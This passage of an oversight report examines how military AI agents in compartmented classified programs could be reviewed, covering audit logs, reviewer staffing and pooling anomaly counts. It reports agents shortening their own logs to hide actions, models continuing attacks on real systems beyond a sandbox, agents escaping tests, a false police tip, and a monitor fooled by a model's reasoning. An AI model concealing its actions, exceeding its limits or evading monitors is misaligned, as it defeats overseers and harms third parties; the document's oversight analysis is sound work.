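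Intelligence agencies have long faced a similar problem with their officers, whom they employ to deceive foreigners but need to be honest at home. Graves points to Robert Hanssen, who worked in counterintelligence at the FBI while spying for Moscow for more than two decades. Routine monitoring did not catch him, and the FBI identified him only after obtaining evidence from a Russian source.

### An agent that removes too many traces

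Suppose the orders for the port mission also require the agent to remove its traces from the port's computers afterwards, so that the port's engineers cannot learn how it got in. The agent does this, but it also shortens its own action log on the unit's network, reducing the hour it spent inside the port's systems to a single line marking cleanup as complete.

Any of four explanations would produce the same line in the log. The agent may have applied the instruction to remove traces too broadly. The unit may have set the agent to condense long records to save space. The orders may have restricted what the log could contain, in case somebody stole it. Or the agent may have been hiding that it had cut the hospital's power.

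A reviewer who is fully read in can compare the log with the orders. The orders cover the port's computers but do not mention the unit's own log, so she can conclude that the agent was told to delete its traces at the port but not to shorten its record. To find out why it did so, she can ask the commander what the wording meant, check how the unit configured the agent and look for other records of the missing hour. As Graves notes, people can copy and test an AI agent in ways that are impossible with a human officer. The reviewer could give a copy the same instructions in a sandbox and see whether it shortens its log again, although a repeat would not prove what the agent was trying to achieve. If the orders had said "leave no record of the access", even she would have to rely on the commander's account of what that meant.

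A reviewer with only a Top Secret clearance would normally see neither document. Suppose the unit gives him a copy of the log with the system names and mission details blacked out. He sees a series of deletions and then a one-hour gap. He can conclude that part of the record is missing, but not which deletions took place on the port's computers or whether the orders called for the gap. He may report an agent that did exactly what its commander wanted, or overlook one that concealed a serious mistake. He can only ask someone inside the compartment and decide whether to believe the answer.

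A third reviewer receives only a summary, according to which the mission succeeded and the agent removed its traces. Both statements are true, and she has no sign that anything is missing. She can conclude only that a person or an agent reported a success. Staff already use agents on the Pentagon's unclassified platform to draft after-action reports, and if the port agent had drafted this summary, she would be relying on the agent's account of its own conduct. A human author would be better only if they had looked at the full log and noticed the gap.

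### Requiring a complete internal record

Armed forces could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring an internal record of everything an agent does on every mission. The agent could still delete its traces from an enemy's computers, but its own side's log would have to include every deletion. Any gap in the log would then be a breach, because no order could excuse it. Under this rule, the reviewer with only a clearance could have reported the missing hour without knowing anything about the port.

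This is a strong objection to the idea that reviewers need to know the mission, and existing doctrine gives it some support. The Joint Chiefs' manual tells planners to make sure that deceptions using cyber forces are "tracked, recorded, and deconflicted" with other operations. It does not require a record of every step, and the published passage covers planning, not AI agents. But it assumes that commanders can deceive an enemy while keeping an honest account for their own side. AISI's incident also suggests that this is possible. The agent changed its public activity to look harmless, yet AISI could describe the changes afterwards, presumably because it had its own record of the run. It would be better still to have separate software write the log and to give the agent no way to alter or shorten it.

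The rule would lose much of its value if it had exceptions, but commanders might have good reasons to want some. An agent running on a device in enemy territory might be unable to transmit its log, and a complete log would give valuable intelligence to anyone who captured the device. If shorter records are lawful on some missions, a gap no longer proves a breach, and the reviewer again needs the orders to find out whether this was such a mission.

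The reviewer also needs a way to check the record. The port agent's log is in the software's sub-compartment, so a reviewer outside it would have to take someone's word that the log was complete. Software could report whether any entries were missing without revealing what the others contained. This check would reveal very little about the mission and would catch the shortened log, but a mission whose log spans several compartments would need it in each one.

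A reviewer who had not seen the orders could not tell from even a perfect log that the power cut hit the wrong target, and would take it for a success. Labeling each system in the log as friendly or hostile would not reveal the error, because the radar and the hospital's power supply both belong to the port and would get the same label.

Anthropic's tests include a civilian version of this fault. Claude models were supposed to attack simulated targets in a sealed environment, and their instructions said they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access anyway, and they broke into the systems of real organizations. According to Help Net Security, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to treating the exercise as a simulation. Attacks on real and simulated companies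 can involve much the same commands, so a reviewer would need to know which targets the test allowed.

Storing transcripts of these tests was not enough to alert Anthropic to the break-ins. It found three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent, and announced them on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

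AI reviewers can also misjudge the records they do read. METR used AI models to help analyze an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The agents' reasoning often swayed these models, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An AI reviewer inside a compartment could likewise believe an agent that described an unauthorized deletion as part of its orders, especially if the reviewer had no copy of those orders.

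## Too few cleared reviewers

People admitted to a compartment can oversee what is inside only if they have the time and skill to do so. A reviewer of a military AI agent needs a clearance, admission to the program and enough understanding of AI to tell from an action log whether the agent behaved as it should. Nobody outside the government knows how many people meet all of these conditions, and the government may not know either. Official figures on clearances and staffing give some idea of how hard it would be to add more reviewers.

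### Clearing a newcomer

In early 2026 the government took an average of 148 days to vet someone for a high-risk position, a category that includes Top Secret clearances, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees the reform of government vetting, expected about 146 days for the following quarter. Its target is 75 days. The average was down from 220 days in the summer of 2025, but these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

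Contractors wait longer, an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. The 243-day average covers every case, including the slowest. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that the government-wide figures also include a very large number of military recruits. Those figures are therefore a poor guide for an AI engineer at a private company.

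All such figures need some caution, because GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data agencies had submitted was inaccurate, a third by 20% or more. The agencies then changed their method, starting with data for fiscal year 2025, so the recent improvement is probably real. It follows a period, from fiscal 2022 to 2025, in which GAO found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance kept lengthening.

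These waits matter less if the reviewer already has a clearance, as many people do. The government now continuously checks the records of about 984,000 contractors alone, though not all of them hold Top Secret clearances. When someone the Pentagon has already vetted moves to another part of the department, accepting the earlier vetting takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The new reviewer would still have to be admitted to each special access program (SAP), and there appears to be no public official figure for how long that takes. Industry representatives have complained that an unresolved question in someone's vetting can halt a move into a SAP, with no reliable timeline for settling it.

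The government also lets about 80% of new workers start before their vetting is complete. The decision to let them start takes 24 days on average for high-risk positions. A new reviewer could learn how agents fail while waiting for a clearance, but could not read a program's logs until receiving it.

Clearance times are therefore a modest obstacle to moving an experienced military auditor into the job but a large one to hiring an AI specialist from a company or university. Program managers who want reviewers quickly will probably choose the auditor and try to teach her about AI.

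### Pay, rooms and job cuts

No official source appears to publish what AI specialists with clearances earn or how many more the Pentagon needs. ClearanceJobs describes contractors as "competing aggressively for cleared talent", but it makes its money from that competition. AI companies very probably pay more than the federal government does, and they can put far more people on a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during 2026. By comparison, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons tests across the whole department had 45 authorized civilian posts in January.

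Reviewers also normally need a seat in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room built and approved for reading compartmented intelligence, because they cannot take the material to an ordinary desk. The testing office's experience shows that a shortage of seats can occur, but the government does not publish how many are free, so the size of any shortage across the department is unknown.

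The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about 10% of the total, according to *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026). Under a hiring freeze that began that February, managers needed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's approval to fill a vacant civilian post. GAO concluded that the department had no plan for reviewing how the cuts had affected its work, and the department agreed to GAO's recommendation that it develop a plan for sharing the lessons. The number of eliminated positions that involved checking software, or any other work, is not public. Congress could not easily replace any reviewers lost, because the rules let so few of its staff into SAPs.

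### The Pentagon's testing office

The best-documented shortage is at the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. The office sets testing policy, approves test plans for the largest weapons programs and reports the results. It does not watch live missions, so even fully staffed it would not have seen the agent cut the hospital's power. But it depends on technical experts who can enter classified programs and do not work for the units they check, and agent review would need the same kind of people. The office oversees SAPs only as far as its staffing permits, so when it loses staff, it can examine fewer of them.

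On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end all contractor support within a week. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of the best systems to troops, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The redundancy argument has some basis because the military services have their own test teams, as Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) notes.

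*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Defense News, 2025) cites unnamed sources who offered another motive. The office had just decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense project, and officials worried that the oversight would slow the project and raise its cost. The sources called that decision the final provocation after years of friction with the military services. Hegseth's memo does not mention Golden Dome.

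GAO examined the results a year later. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorized civilian positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
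| Cyber assessment program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts give different figures for the office's civilian staff before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, while a defense official told Defense News that the office had 82 civilians. The published accounts agree that the number was cut to 30 but do not explain why their starting figures differ.

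The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staffing was one reason, but some programs had also ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The list still shrank proportionally less than the staff. Before the cut, the office had about three programs for each authorized civilian position. Dividing the shorter list by later staffing levels gives almost six at the low point in June 2025 and nearly four in January 2026.

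The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor managing it had to stop work. Reduced access to secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified programs. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs more of these rooms and whether the law should explicitly require it to oversee classified programs in some form.

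The officers said the cuts raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with faults nobody had documented. They had an interest in saying so, but they also knew the work best. GAO reported a risk and did not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts. It also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes. The cyber program, whose staff probably have the skills closest to an agent reviewer's, had regained nearly all its posts by January.

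The office has little spare capacity for new kinds of oversight. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts in fast-track weapons development, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Outsiders can also see less of its work now that it has taken its public annual reports, including old ones, offline. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress objected that the law requires an unclassified version and asked when the reports would return.

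Hegseth's decision caused this shortage, not compartment rules. A later secretary could reverse the decision, but rebuilding the staff would take longer than cutting it did. The memo allowed seven days for giving dismissed staff their notices. A newcomer replacing one of them could need five months of vetting before reading any classified test results.

### How much three people can read

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent from the port mission logs 20,000 actions in a day. Three reviewers each read 150 entries in an eight-hour day, spending about three minutes on each. Together they read 450 entries, or 2.25% of the log.

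Suppose a wrong act leaves ten telltale entries scattered through the day's log. If the reviewers choose entries at random, their chance of reading at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − 0.0225)¹⁰, or about 20%. Thirty reviewers would read 22.5% of the log and have about a 92% chance.

Reading an entry helps only if the reviewer sees that something is wrong with it. If a wrong act leaves *k* telltale entries, people read a share *f* of the log, and a reader recognizes a telltale entry with probability *r*, the chance of catching the act is 1 − (1 − *fr*)ᵏ. The table shows this chance for an act that leaves ten telltale entries and for one that leaves a single entry.

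| Reviewers | Share of log read | Ten entries, all recognizable | Ten entries, half recognized | One entry, recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 54% | 32% | 8% |
| 30 | 22.5% | 92% | 70% | 23% |

Poor recognition cuts the small team's chances almost in half. It reduces the chances of the team of thirty by less, because they will usually come across more than one of the ten entries, and if they miss one they may still recognize another.

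But the calculation assumes that reviewers miss entries independently of one another. They probably share blind spots, for example if none of them has read the mission's orders. If there is a 50% chance that the whole team is blind to a particular kind of wrong act, thirty reviewers will catch it only about 46% of the time, and adding more reviewers could not raise that above 50%.

Random reading is better at catching repeated errors than single ones. If the agent made the same ten-entry error every day, three reviewers who could recognize it would have about a 90% chance of finding it within ten working days. That would be too late for the hospital, but it could prevent the same error on later missions.

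The ten entries might also be consecutive in the log. A single command is hard to judge without the ones around it, so each reviewer might prefer to read an unbroken run of 150 entries. The chance that any of the three runs includes part of the wrong act is then about 2.4%, although a reviewer who found it would usually see most of it. A small team therefore has to choose between sampling more of the day and reading enough context to understand each command.

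Reading everything would take 134 people. At the illustrative leak odds used earlier, adding that many to a list of 200 raises the yearly chance of a leak from 18% to 28%, while adding thirty raises it to about 21%. A commander might accept thirty, but would have good reason to ask whether software could do the reading instead.

### Letting software choose what people read

A sensible unit would choose which log entries its reviewers read, rather than have them read at random. It could require them to read every deletion and every command sent to outside equipment, and skip routine searches. It could also run software over the whole log and pass only suspicious entries to people.

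Anthropic did something like this when it widened its search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. This first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person reviewing 150 transcripts a day would need about 61,000 working days to read the flagged ones, and some transcripts record many hours of work.

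If software flagged the same share of the port agent's log, it would send reviewers 380 entries, which three people could read by the end of the day. If all ten telltale entries were among them, and reviewers had an independent 50% chance of recognizing each one, they would catch at least one 99.9% of the time. With software this good, three people would do better than thirty reading entries at random, so a small team could oversee a busy agent.

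The software has to flag the right entries, though. Anthropic knew to look for signs of internet access, since any break-in to a real company would have left them. A rule that flagged every command to an outside controller would have caught the power cut at the port, but it might also flag so many ordinary commands that the unit would narrow it. The person writing the rules, or the software itself, would need the mission's orders to narrow it safely.

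In Anthropic's own tests, its new monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Another set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole episode as a simulation. Anthropic ran these tests after it knew about the incidents, so its monitors could do worse against a new kind of failure.

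Automated flags also create work for people. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's automated checks were finding faults in the practice tasks and surrounding software it uses to train models. A person had to decide each case, and the checks began to find faults faster than the company could deal with them. It later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the flags. The government has had a similar problem with security clearances. It replaced most periodic reinvestigations with automated record checks, and in one quarter of 2026 the number of pending cases in which an alert needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000.

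A military unit would have to staff for its own rate of alerts. If the software flagged 10% of the port agent's log instead of 1.9%, the unit would need 14 reviewers to keep up, and a unit with three would have to ignore most of the alerts or rush through them. Automated triage greatly reduces the number of people who have to read logs, and better software can lower the alert rate. But a compartment still needs a few people who understand both the agent and the mission, because someone has to check the hard cases.

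### A false police tip

An unclassified incident shows how long a wrong act can go unnoticed even when no compartment limits who can review it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police department's tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives.

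Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's staff could read both the transcript and the instructions, and they had some of the world's best AI models to help them search. But the company had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company came across the tip during a wider review it began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. The transcript had apparently been available all along, and nobody had a particular reason to look at it.

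The tip did little harm, but a company can also take months to find a more damaging incident. Anthropic did not find Claude's January break-in until August. Such delays can happen without compartmented secrecy, so removing the compartments around military agents would not by itself get their logs read.

Compartments would make a delay like this harder to end. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Philadelphia police could check their own records once Anthropic told them what to look for, and that Trump administration officials responded to the company's report by requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents. The US military is unlikely to notify the engineers at a hostile port. Anthropic could also widen its search at once, using any staff and models it liked. To do the same, a SAP manager would first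 have to get each extra reviewer admitted to the program. If the reviewers were AI specialists from industry without clearances, they might not start reading for another eight months.

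## Audit records divided by compartment

Even reviewers with enough time and skill depend on what a computer system logs about an agent and on whether they are allowed to read the log. In a special access program (SAP), the log normally stays in the same compartment as the mission, so each compartment holds only a small part of the evidence about how agents behave. If an agent works in several compartments, almost nobody may be allowed to read its full log.

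### What a SAP system records

The main public rulebook for logging is the Department of Defense's *Joint Special Access Program (SAP) Implementation Guide (JSIG)* (2016). It was due for renewal within five years, but the public version is now ten years old. The department's 2025 security manual still requires SAP systems to follow the guide "or its successor". The department may have a newer version that it has not published.

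Under the guide, a system must log logins and any attempt to create, open, change or delete a security-relevant file. It must also log printing, copying to removable media, changes to user accounts and the use of administrator powers. Each entry gives the user's ID, the action, whether it succeeded, the time and the workstation. Staff must review the entries at least weekly for "inappropriate or unusual activity".

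Programs must keep these records for five years if they concern SAP data, compared with one year for ordinary Top Secret information. According to the guide, investigators in espionage cases often need old records to work out what a spy could have read. Old records would also help with investigating agents. Anthropic took until August to find a break-in that Claude had carried out in January, and a SAP unit that learned of a similar failure could search years of records for earlier cases. However, the official who authorizes a system may shorten the retention period for some missions, including tactical ones.

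These rules could reveal that the port agent shortened its own action log. The system's separate audit trail should show when the file changed and which account changed it. The guide describes weekly backups of audit records to a different machine, but an agent that shortened its log within the hour would usually do so before the next backup. Investigators would then know that something was missing but might never recover it.

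The power cut would be much harder to find this way. The guide's minimum entry has no field for the agent's instructions, its reasoning or the text it produced. Security staff would see an authorized account running approved software. A program may record more, such as the full text of commands that use administrator powers, but the guide doesn't require it. *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, a contractor's commentary published by Federal News Network, proposes a fuller record for AI tools, covering who asked what, which model ran, which data it retrieved and which access filters applied. An agent's log would also need to include every tool call.

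Logs organized by user ID can also hide that an agent acted. According to WIRED's sources, the Accenture employee gave an agent their login credentials, so the network's records presumably showed the employee at work for two months. The guide already offers a partial fix, since it calls for recording both the "entity that initiated" an event and the one that completed it. If a unit gave its agent a separate account, the log could name the person who set the task and the agent that carried it out.

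Some systems may also keep running when logging stops. The guide advises that on tactical systems an audit failure "should not interfere with continued normal operation" of anything mission-critical. This makes sense for a ship's radar, which should not shut down because a disk is full, but an AI agent on such a system could keep acting with no record of what it did.

### Why the log stays in the compartment

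The guide requires staff to protect a log at the same level as the system it came from until someone reviews it and decides its actual classification. A reviewer outside the compartment therefore has to wait for someone inside to read the log first. If the port agent logs 20,000 actions in a day, the people inside must do most of the review that the outsider was supposed to help with.

A security officer might soon clear a list of login times for wider reading, because it reveals little. An agent's log reveals more, because it copies much of what the agent reads and writes. The log therefore takes on the restrictions of every source and system the agent uses. When the port agent looks up the radar crew's shift changes, the answer goes into its log and reveals that the United States is intercepting the port's calls. When the agent sends a command to the radar controller, the log shows how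 the secret software works.

Even inside the program, few people have a reason to open these records. The guide tells organizations to limit access to the audit role and names computer security managers and system administrators as the people who should be able to review logs. The *SAP Manual Retention Guidelines* from DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, list the local SAP security office, the government program office and the program security officer as the holders of Top Secret computer audit reports. Their staff are well placed to notice a stolen password, but their main job is protecting the program's secrets.

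Some information does reach officials outside a single program. The Department of Defense's 2025 manual gives the director of the National Security Agency, in cooperation with department officials, oversight of cybersecurity on SAP networks. Units must report security incidents to the program's security manager or officer within 24 hours, and incidents that affect programs under several security authorities go on to the SAP central office. That office is also responsible for identifying security trends across the department's SAPs.

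The department therefore has a way to connect problems in different compartments, at least when they involve leaks, intrusions or spies. No information leaked in the power cut, and the agent used software it was supposed to use, so a security officer could reasonably decide the power cut was not a security incident, even if the commander later decided it was a terrible mistake.

### Insider-threat programs and AI

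Governments also watch their own cleared staff, because a spy or a careless employee can do great damage with legitimate access. US standards from 2012 call for monitoring user activity on all classified government networks. In the memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the government should treat AI models as possible insiders too. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behavior.

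The memo starts from the government's definition of insider risk, which is that someone with authorized access will use it "wittingly or unwittingly" in a way that harms national security. A model on a classified network has authorized access and could do harm by leaking a document, sabotaging a task or making a mistake, and the definition doesn't require malice. But most existing rules describe an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so the programs that look for insiders may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "coverage gap" and suggest that it could make AI models a greater risk than human staff, whom detection programs already cover.

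The Department of Defense's SAP training guide supports the claim that these programs look for human insiders. Its signs of an insider threat include long-term job dissatisfaction, unexplained money, bullying, workplace violence and attempts to get information the job does not require. Only the last would help identify an AI agent that poses such a threat.

The gap is probably narrower than the memo suggests. The SAP guide's logging rules apply to whatever happens on a system, and its guidance mentions "user/process identifiers", so the rules can cover software as well as people. Under the 2025 manual, staff are to report insider-threat information involving the "loss or degradation" of the department's resources, and that passage does not require that a person caused the loss. In March, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) notified agencies that the ordinary rules on protecting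 classified information and controlling access to it apply to AI systems, but its notice did not mention audit logs or agents. A security officer who suspected an agent could probably find a rule under which to report it, but an officer working from a checklist about people might not think to look for one.

The memo also goes too far when it calls AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from human personnel. An agent has no debts or foreign relatives to check, but investigators can test copies of it. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that misbehave in contrived tests may not do so in real use.

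The memo recommends that the government test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, block harmful actions, and decide in advance what behavior would end a model's access. The advice is sensible, although Apollo has an interest in testing because it does that work itself. Changing a definition to include AI agents would be easy. Monitoring would be harder to arrange in a SAP, where only people with access could read the alerts.

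### Twelve compartments with one odd event each

Even if every compartment monitors its agents well, the staff in each may see too little to recognize a fault that affects agents in all the compartments. Suppose that twelve compartments use agents built on the same model. From experience, staff in each one expect an average of 0.5 odd events a month, such as an unexplained deletion that turns out to be harmless. If the events happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one event in a given compartment in a month is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

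In one month, each of the twelve compartments has one odd event. No security officer has much reason to worry, because a single compartment has at least one such event in 39% of ordinary months.

Someone who could see all twelve reports would count twelve events where they expected six. The chance of twelve or more in an ordinary month is

1 − Σ (e^(−6) × 6ᵏ / k!), summed from k = 0 to 11,

which is about 2%. This would probably be enough to start an inquiry. Partial pooling helps too. If each compartment has one event, three compartments together would reach or exceed their total about 19% of the time by chance, and six would do so about 8% of the time.

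The 2% is the chance that an ordinary month would look this bad, not the chance that nothing is wrong. To estimate the chance that nothing is wrong, the investigator needs to know roughly how often faults occur. Suppose that in one month out of twenty a faulty update doubles the rate of odd events everywhere. One event in one compartment is about 1.2 times as likely in a faulty month as in an ordinary one, so it raises the probability of a fault from 5% to only 6%. Twelve events across all twelve compartments are about ten times as likely in a faulty month, so they raise the probability to about 35%. An overseer with the pooled figures would have good reason to investigate but would be wrong to assume that the model was broken.

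This calculation depends heavily on knowing the normal rate. If the true average were 0.7 events per compartment instead of 0.5, twelve or more events would occur in about 14% of ordinary months. New agents lack the long history needed to estimate the rate, and the definition of an odd event might differ among the twelve compartments. A harmless software change could also cause a burst of unusual entries in all of them at once, though an overseer would presumably want to know about that too.

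Still, pooling requires much less access than reading logs. Each compartment could send one number a month to the SAP central office, which already knows which programs exist. The office would learn from it that a program used agents and roughly how often they behaved strangely, but almost nothing about the program's mission. No one would need to open the logs unless the total looked suspicious.

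The existing rules partly address this. The Department of Defense's SAP guide describes comparing audit records from "different repositories" so that an organization can see activity across all its systems. This comparison is an enhancement, meaning an addition to the basic rules that applies only where a system's security requirements include it. Separate organizations share audit records by agreement. The guide says that one organization's records may not be enough to tell whether someone from another organization used its information properly.

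No public rule appears to require programs to report or pool odd events involving agents. The model's developer might spot the pattern if it received reports from all twelve compartments, but isolated networks can keep those reports from reaching it. Compartments therefore make shared faults harder to notice. The department could easily solve this part of the problem without admitting anyone new to a SAP.

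### An agent that draws on several compartments

Pooling counts helps little when one agent's work spans several compartments, because a reviewer may need the full log to understand what the agent did. The port agent uses the intercepted calls, the secret software and the mission's orders, so only people with access to all three may read its whole log.

Suppose a command has 400 cleared staff, and each of three compartments is open to a tenth of them. If access to one compartment is independent of access to the others, the expected number of staff with access to all three is 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.4. There is about a 67% chance that nobody has access to all three. With two compartments, the expected number would be four.

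Real access lists overlap more than this, because the people who plan a mission need to know about its different parts. If half of the 40 people in the first compartment were also in the second, and half of those were in the third, ten people could read the whole log. In the port mission, the commander has access to everything. If no one else does, the agent has no independent reviewer, because the only person who can read the whole log is the one using the agent.

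The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024) allows people with access to a higher tier to inherit access to the tiers below it, which can change these numbers completely. If all three compartments sat under one umbrella and eight people had access at the umbrella level, all eight could read the agent's log, even if the compartments' access lists had no names in common.

Inheritance would help less with the port agent. A reviewer with access to the tier above could see the software and the orders, but would still need separate approval for the intercepts, which are sensitive compartmented information. The reviewer of an agent that worked across several umbrellas would face the same difficulty, unless they belonged to a suitable portfolio or were one of the officials with access to all of the department's SAPs.

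Before 2024 the rules on reviewers' access were more explicit. The Department of Defense's 2013 instruction, since cancelled, treated eligible employees assigned to audit, investigate or oversee special access programs as having a need to know. A similar rule for people who review agents would remove one of the judgments that approving officials now make case by case.

The Department of Defense also has some experience with material that mixes secrets from different programs. Its 2025 manual normally requires two people to destroy SAP material that staff must formally account for, and both must have access to every SAP in it. Units presumably find such pairs fairly often, or the rule would be unworkable. But destroying a document takes minutes, whereas reviewing a busy agent would take much of someone's working week.

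A unit could avoid the shortage by splitting the log so that people in each compartment review only their own part. They might then miss a mistake that is visible only when the parts are read together. Suppose the port agent learns from an intercepted call that the radar crew changes shift at 2 a.m. It then sends the logistics officer, who has only a Secret clearance, a note advising the convoy to pass the port at that time. A reviewer of the intercepts would see an authorized search, and a reviewer of the Secret network would see a routine message about a timetable. Someone would have to compare the two entries to realize that the agent may have passed on information from the intercepted call.

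Matching entries can be difficult even for someone who has both logs. The SAP guide requires time stamps precise to at least a minute, but an agent that takes 20,000 actions in a day averages about 14 a minute. A unit that recorded times only to the minute would often be unable to tell which action came first. More precise time stamps would solve this, as would giving each task a number that appears in every log that records the task.

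### Confining an agent to one compartment

All of these difficulties are worse for an agent that works across compartments, and there is a strong argument for confining each agent to one. An agent that can read only one compartment can leak only that compartment's secrets. If its tools reach only one system, it cannot directly damage the others. These limits work even if nobody reads its log, and they protect against failures that no reviewer has thought of. Armed forces created compartments partly because some trusted people turn out to be spies, and the same caution makes sense for AI models whose behavior nobody can fully predict.

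Assistants with access to everything would undo this protection. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, who warns that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst who worked on Iraq could ask for the real names of the agency's sources in an Asian country. Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares data for secure AI systems, so he benefits from this worry, but it is reasonable.

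The usual solution is to keep secret documents out of the model's training and put them in separate libraries. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the library she is allowed to use and gives the model the relevant passages. If a library for analysts working on Iraq contains no documents about Chinese military technology, no question can extract one from it. According to German, these systems are often set to erase questions and answers after each session. Erasing them protects secrets but removes much of what a reviewer would want to read, unless a separate log keeps a copy.

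Confining each agent to one compartment limits how much a single failure can expose. Suppose any agent has a 1% chance each year of exposing everything it can read, through its own fault or because a spy manipulates it. If twelve compartments each have their own agent and the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is about 11%, and it will nearly always involve a single compartment. If one agent serves all twelve, the chance is only 1%, but an exposure would reveal all twelve compartments' secrets at once. The average number of compartments exposed per year is 0.12 in both cases.

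On these assumptions, confinement makes a disaster much less likely but does not reduce the average loss. There are good reasons to care more about the disaster. Secrets can be worth more in combination, as when one list gives code names and another gives the real names behind them. A spy would also try much harder to manipulate an agent that could read everything. But the twelve agents may all run the same model. One weakness could then affect all of them, and their failures would not be independent.

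In a Federal News Network commentary, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions favors an arrangement between these two. He would keep a single index in which every passage carries tags for its classification and compartments, and software would filter out whatever the user may not see. He objects that separate "bins" of data create duplicates and lose context. A single index would make it easier to connect related information, but containment would depend on every tag being right. Wilcom describes a possible failure in which the system retrieves a document above the analyst's access level and uses it to write a summary, and the analyst never learns that the summary contains a secret.

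The two basic arrangements compare as follows.

| Question | One agent per compartment | One agent across compartments |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the agent leak? | One compartment's secrets | Secrets from every compartment it can read |
| Which systems could it damage? | Those its tools reach from that compartment | Those its tools reach from any of the compartments |
| Who could review its whole log? | People with access to that compartment | Only people with access to all of them |
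| How would overseers notice a shared fault? | By pooling counts from the compartments | By reading one log, if anyone may |
| How would they trace information between compartments? | By matching records on both sides of each transfer | By reading one log, if anyone may |

Compartments can make agents easier to oversee if each agent stays inside one, because confinement contains the agent better and usually leaves more people able to review it. An agent that works across compartments produces a more complete record, but that is of little value if no independent reviewer is allowed to read it. For most work, armed forces would probably do best to confine each agent to one compartment and pool the counts of odd events across compartments.

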